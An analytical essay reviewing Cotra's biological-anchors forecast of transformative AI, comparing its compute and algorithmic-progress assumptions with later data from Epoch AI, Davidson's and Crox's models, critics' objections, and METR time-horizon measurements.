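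### Cotra's market argument

Cotra thought very low compute requirements were unlikely because some company should already have trained a transformative model, or investors should at least have valued AI much more highly. DeepMind's AlphaStar took about 1e23 FLOP and roughly $1 million to train, and many companies could have spent far more. The lifetime anchor implied a large chance that $30 million to $1 billion would be enough to train a transformative model. Such a model would have raised the value AI adds to the economy from hundreds of billions of dollars a year to hundreds of trillions.

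This is why she ruled out requirements below 1e23 FLOP in her forecast and applied a shrinking penalty up to 1e27. Her conclusion has held up. Companies have since trained models throughout that range, with better algorithms than those of 2020, and the world economy is not growing ten times faster. She also expected AI's economic value to pass through intermediate levels instead of jumping straight to a transformation, and so far it has. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

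In 2020, few companies were trying to build models that used 1e25 to 1e27 FLOP, but such models have since become the basis of a very large industry. The lack of investment in 2020 was therefore weak evidence that larger models would not be valuable.

Companies had some reason to wait. With 2020 algorithms, a model as good as GPT-4 might have taken about 2e26 FLOP. At AlphaStar's price per FLOP, that would have been about $2 billion, a large sum to risk on an unproven product. Cotra's penalty was also small at 2e26 FLOP, so her calculation did not rule out valuable models at that level.

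Cotra could only infer from companies' behaviour whether AGI could be trained with less than 1e27 FLOP. Companies have since tried training runs in that range, and their methods did not produce AGI, but this doesn't show that every method would fail. Steven Byrnes, who thinks an AGI could run on one gaming computer, expects it to use a brain-like algorithm that nobody has discovered. Companies can't use an algorithm they don't know about, so the lack of such a system is little evidence against his view.

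### Why 2052 now looks late

In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model in a report for Open Philanthropy. He asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that the transition would require 10,000 times more effective compute. He also modeled AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten.

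John Crox compared the model's assumptions with Epoch AI's data in 2025, and Scott Alexander's 2026 review applies the results to Cotra's forecast too. These are the yearly multiples:

| Input | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used in training | About 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

The forecast of 2.8 comes from dividing 3.6 by 1.3. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and on the price of computing, but left out the trend towards longer training runs. Algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the error, measured in orders of magnitude. Alexander describes the distance to be covered as 12 orders of magnitude:

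12 ÷ log₁₀(3.6) = about 22 years

12 ÷ log₁₀(10.7) = about 12 years

Counting from 2020, these give 2042 and 2032. Cotra's median was 2052, partly because she capped spending in her model, which eventually slows growth.

Her rate for algorithmic progress came mainly from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six image classifiers designed between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain in efficiency per year.

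Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model because researchers can tune their methods to a well-defined benchmark, but could not yet do that for a transformative task. Such a task might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

The adjustment was in the wrong direction, but it caused the smaller part of the error. If she had kept the rate of 1.7, effective compute in her forecast would have grown about 4.7-fold a year and taken 18 years instead of 22 to cross 12 orders of magnitude. Alexander explains the rest by arguing that matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between hard tasks and easy ones, where researchers have already made the simplest improvements.

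### What the date says about the requirement

Cotra's date could be wrong even if her estimate of the compute required was right. Correcting her underestimate of growth brings the date forward as much as keeping her growth rate and lowering the requirement by about 5.5 orders of magnitude. Forecasters who now expect transformative AI around 2030 therefore need not think her anchors were too high. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year from Astra's 1e30 FLOP, it will reach about 1e34 in late 2030, close to her medium-horizon median of 3e34.

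Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers. But the faster growth rates alone moved the date only to late 2034, from about 2040 in the version of the model Crox started with. The date fell to around 2030 when Crox also lowered the compute required for full automation from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms.

The lower requirement is based on the abilities of recent AI models, not on new evidence about brains. Crox judged that the models of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson had estimated that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute, and Crox used this to estimate how much more compute than the 2024 models full automation would need. The growth rates are rough measurements, but the 2.5% is a judgement that Crox himself found hard to ground in data,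 and about half of the change in date depends on it.

Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022, and Alexander thinks it is probably even earlier now. He puts current opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s, with later dates coming mostly from people who expect present methods to fail.

### What the critics got right

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's forecast was little more than an assumption that Moore's law would continue. Moore's law strictly describes the number of transistors on a chip, but people often use the name for the long fall in the price of computing. So far, higher spending has contributed more to the growth in training compute than falling prices have. Epoch AI reports that the cost of training leading models has risen 3.5-fold a year, while AI chips' performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023. Together these roughly account for the fivefold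 yearly growth in training compute, with spending contributing about three-quarters of it on a logarithmic scale.

The objection would matter more if AGI required a very large amount of compute. At the recent rate, compute grows tenfold about every 17 months. Once spending stops growing, cheaper chips alone would take nearly six years to produce the same increase. A forecast that depends on reaching the long-horizon or evolution anchor therefore relies heavily on hardware continuing to improve.

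nostalgebraist also pointed out, almost in passing, how little support there was for the forecast of algorithmic progress. Cotra had said herself that she had done "very little research" on it. This turned out to be the more important criticism, although nostalgebraist had offered it only as a further reason for doubt.

In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn pointed out that Cotra used wide probability distributions for the compute required, but fixed values for the rates at which algorithms improved and computing became cheaper. He argued that this made the forecast overconfident, and he correctly expected faster algorithmic progress. If Cotra had let algorithmic progress range from 1.3-fold to threefold a year, with the same growth in training compute, the time needed to cross 12 orders of magnitude would have ranged from 22 years down to 13. She did publish conservative and aggressive versions of the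 forecast, but Alexander says that her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median.

Yudkowsky expected a new method to make Cotra's calculation irrelevant. He also argued more broadly that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, people working hard on new ones would probably find something faster first. AI would then arrive early whether or not deep learning succeeded quickly. Alexander thinks this reasoning was sound, although the speedup came from deep learning rather than a new method.

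He doesn't count reasoning models as the change of method that Yudkowsky had in mind, and he thinks their effect is probably too small to matter on a scale of 12 orders of magnitude. There is some evidence that the effect was large, since Epoch AI found that on some benchmarks reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind most language models. But reasoning models fit Cotra's picture better than Yudkowsky's, because they build on large language models instead of replacing them, so developers still benefit from earlier investments in training compute.

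### Testing the horizon assumption

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete without help. A task's length is the time it takes skilled people, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model on this measure in April 2026. He estimated 16 hours for its successor, Claude Mythos, by comparing other models' benchmark scores with their time horizons.

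Based on METR's results, Alexander considers Cotra's short-horizon anchor ruled out, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds but AGI has not arrived. He confuses two kinds of horizon. METR measures the time a person needs for a task that the finished model can do, while Cotra's horizon length is the amount of experience a learner needs before it gets useful feedback. A model could get feedback on every word during training and still learn to complete a task that takes a person twelve hours.

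Developers have done something close to this. They train a model to predict the next word, then move on to longer problems whose answers they can check. If a model could learn long tasks only through enormous amounts of experience with them, reaching a time horizon of 12 hours would take much more compute under Cotra's formula. METR's results are therefore modest evidence for her shorter horizons, but not proof, because companies rarely disclose how much of their training uses long problems. No known training run has reached the short-horizon median of 1e31 FLOP, so that anchor has not been fully tested.

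Alexander also doubts that AGI would need a horizon of years. Most projects are shorter or can be divided into shorter parts, and many employees of AI companies may stay for less than a year and still do valuable work. But dividing a project does not necessarily make the results of a strategic decision appear sooner.

METR's tasks consist mostly of writing code, fixing it and running experiments. Results on them are weak evidence of whether a model could manage people or keep learning a job over several months, the kinds of ability that made Cotra consider long horizons. A model with a time horizon of 12 hours may also finish much sooner than that on tasks that would take a person 12 hours. It fails at about half of those tasks, so an employer who needed dependable work could trust it only with shorter ones.

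### What forecasters use in place of biology

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) lists earlier forecasts based on the brain's speed. In 1999 Moravec moved his date for AGI from 2010 to 2040. Around 2000, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, predicted the late 2020s, as Kurzweil did. Legg's and Kurzweil's dates are closer to current forecasts than Cotra's, even though their estimates left out training. This is a reason not to judge a method by one date, since errors in the compute requirement and in the growth rate can cancel out.

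Many forecasters now extrapolate from what AI systems can do. According to Scott Alexander at Astral Codex Ten, the team behind the AI Futures model guessed that AI would start to speed up its own development substantially once it could handle tasks that take people a few weeks to a few months. A working month is about 170 hours, so a model with a 12-hour time horizon would need fewer than four doublings to reach one month. Alexander cautions that the threshold might correspond to a very different number on METR's time-horizon scale, which does not translate perfectly to real work.

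Forecasts of this kind are easier to check than Cotra's because new models provide new measurements every few months. But the forecaster still has to guess what level is enough, whether in hours of work or in the share of tasks automated, because that number can't be derived from a trend in test results. Some of these forecasts also still rely partly on biology. Davidson based his estimate of the gap in compute between partial and full automation partly on how animals' behaviour changes with brain size, and Crox's date depends on that estimate.
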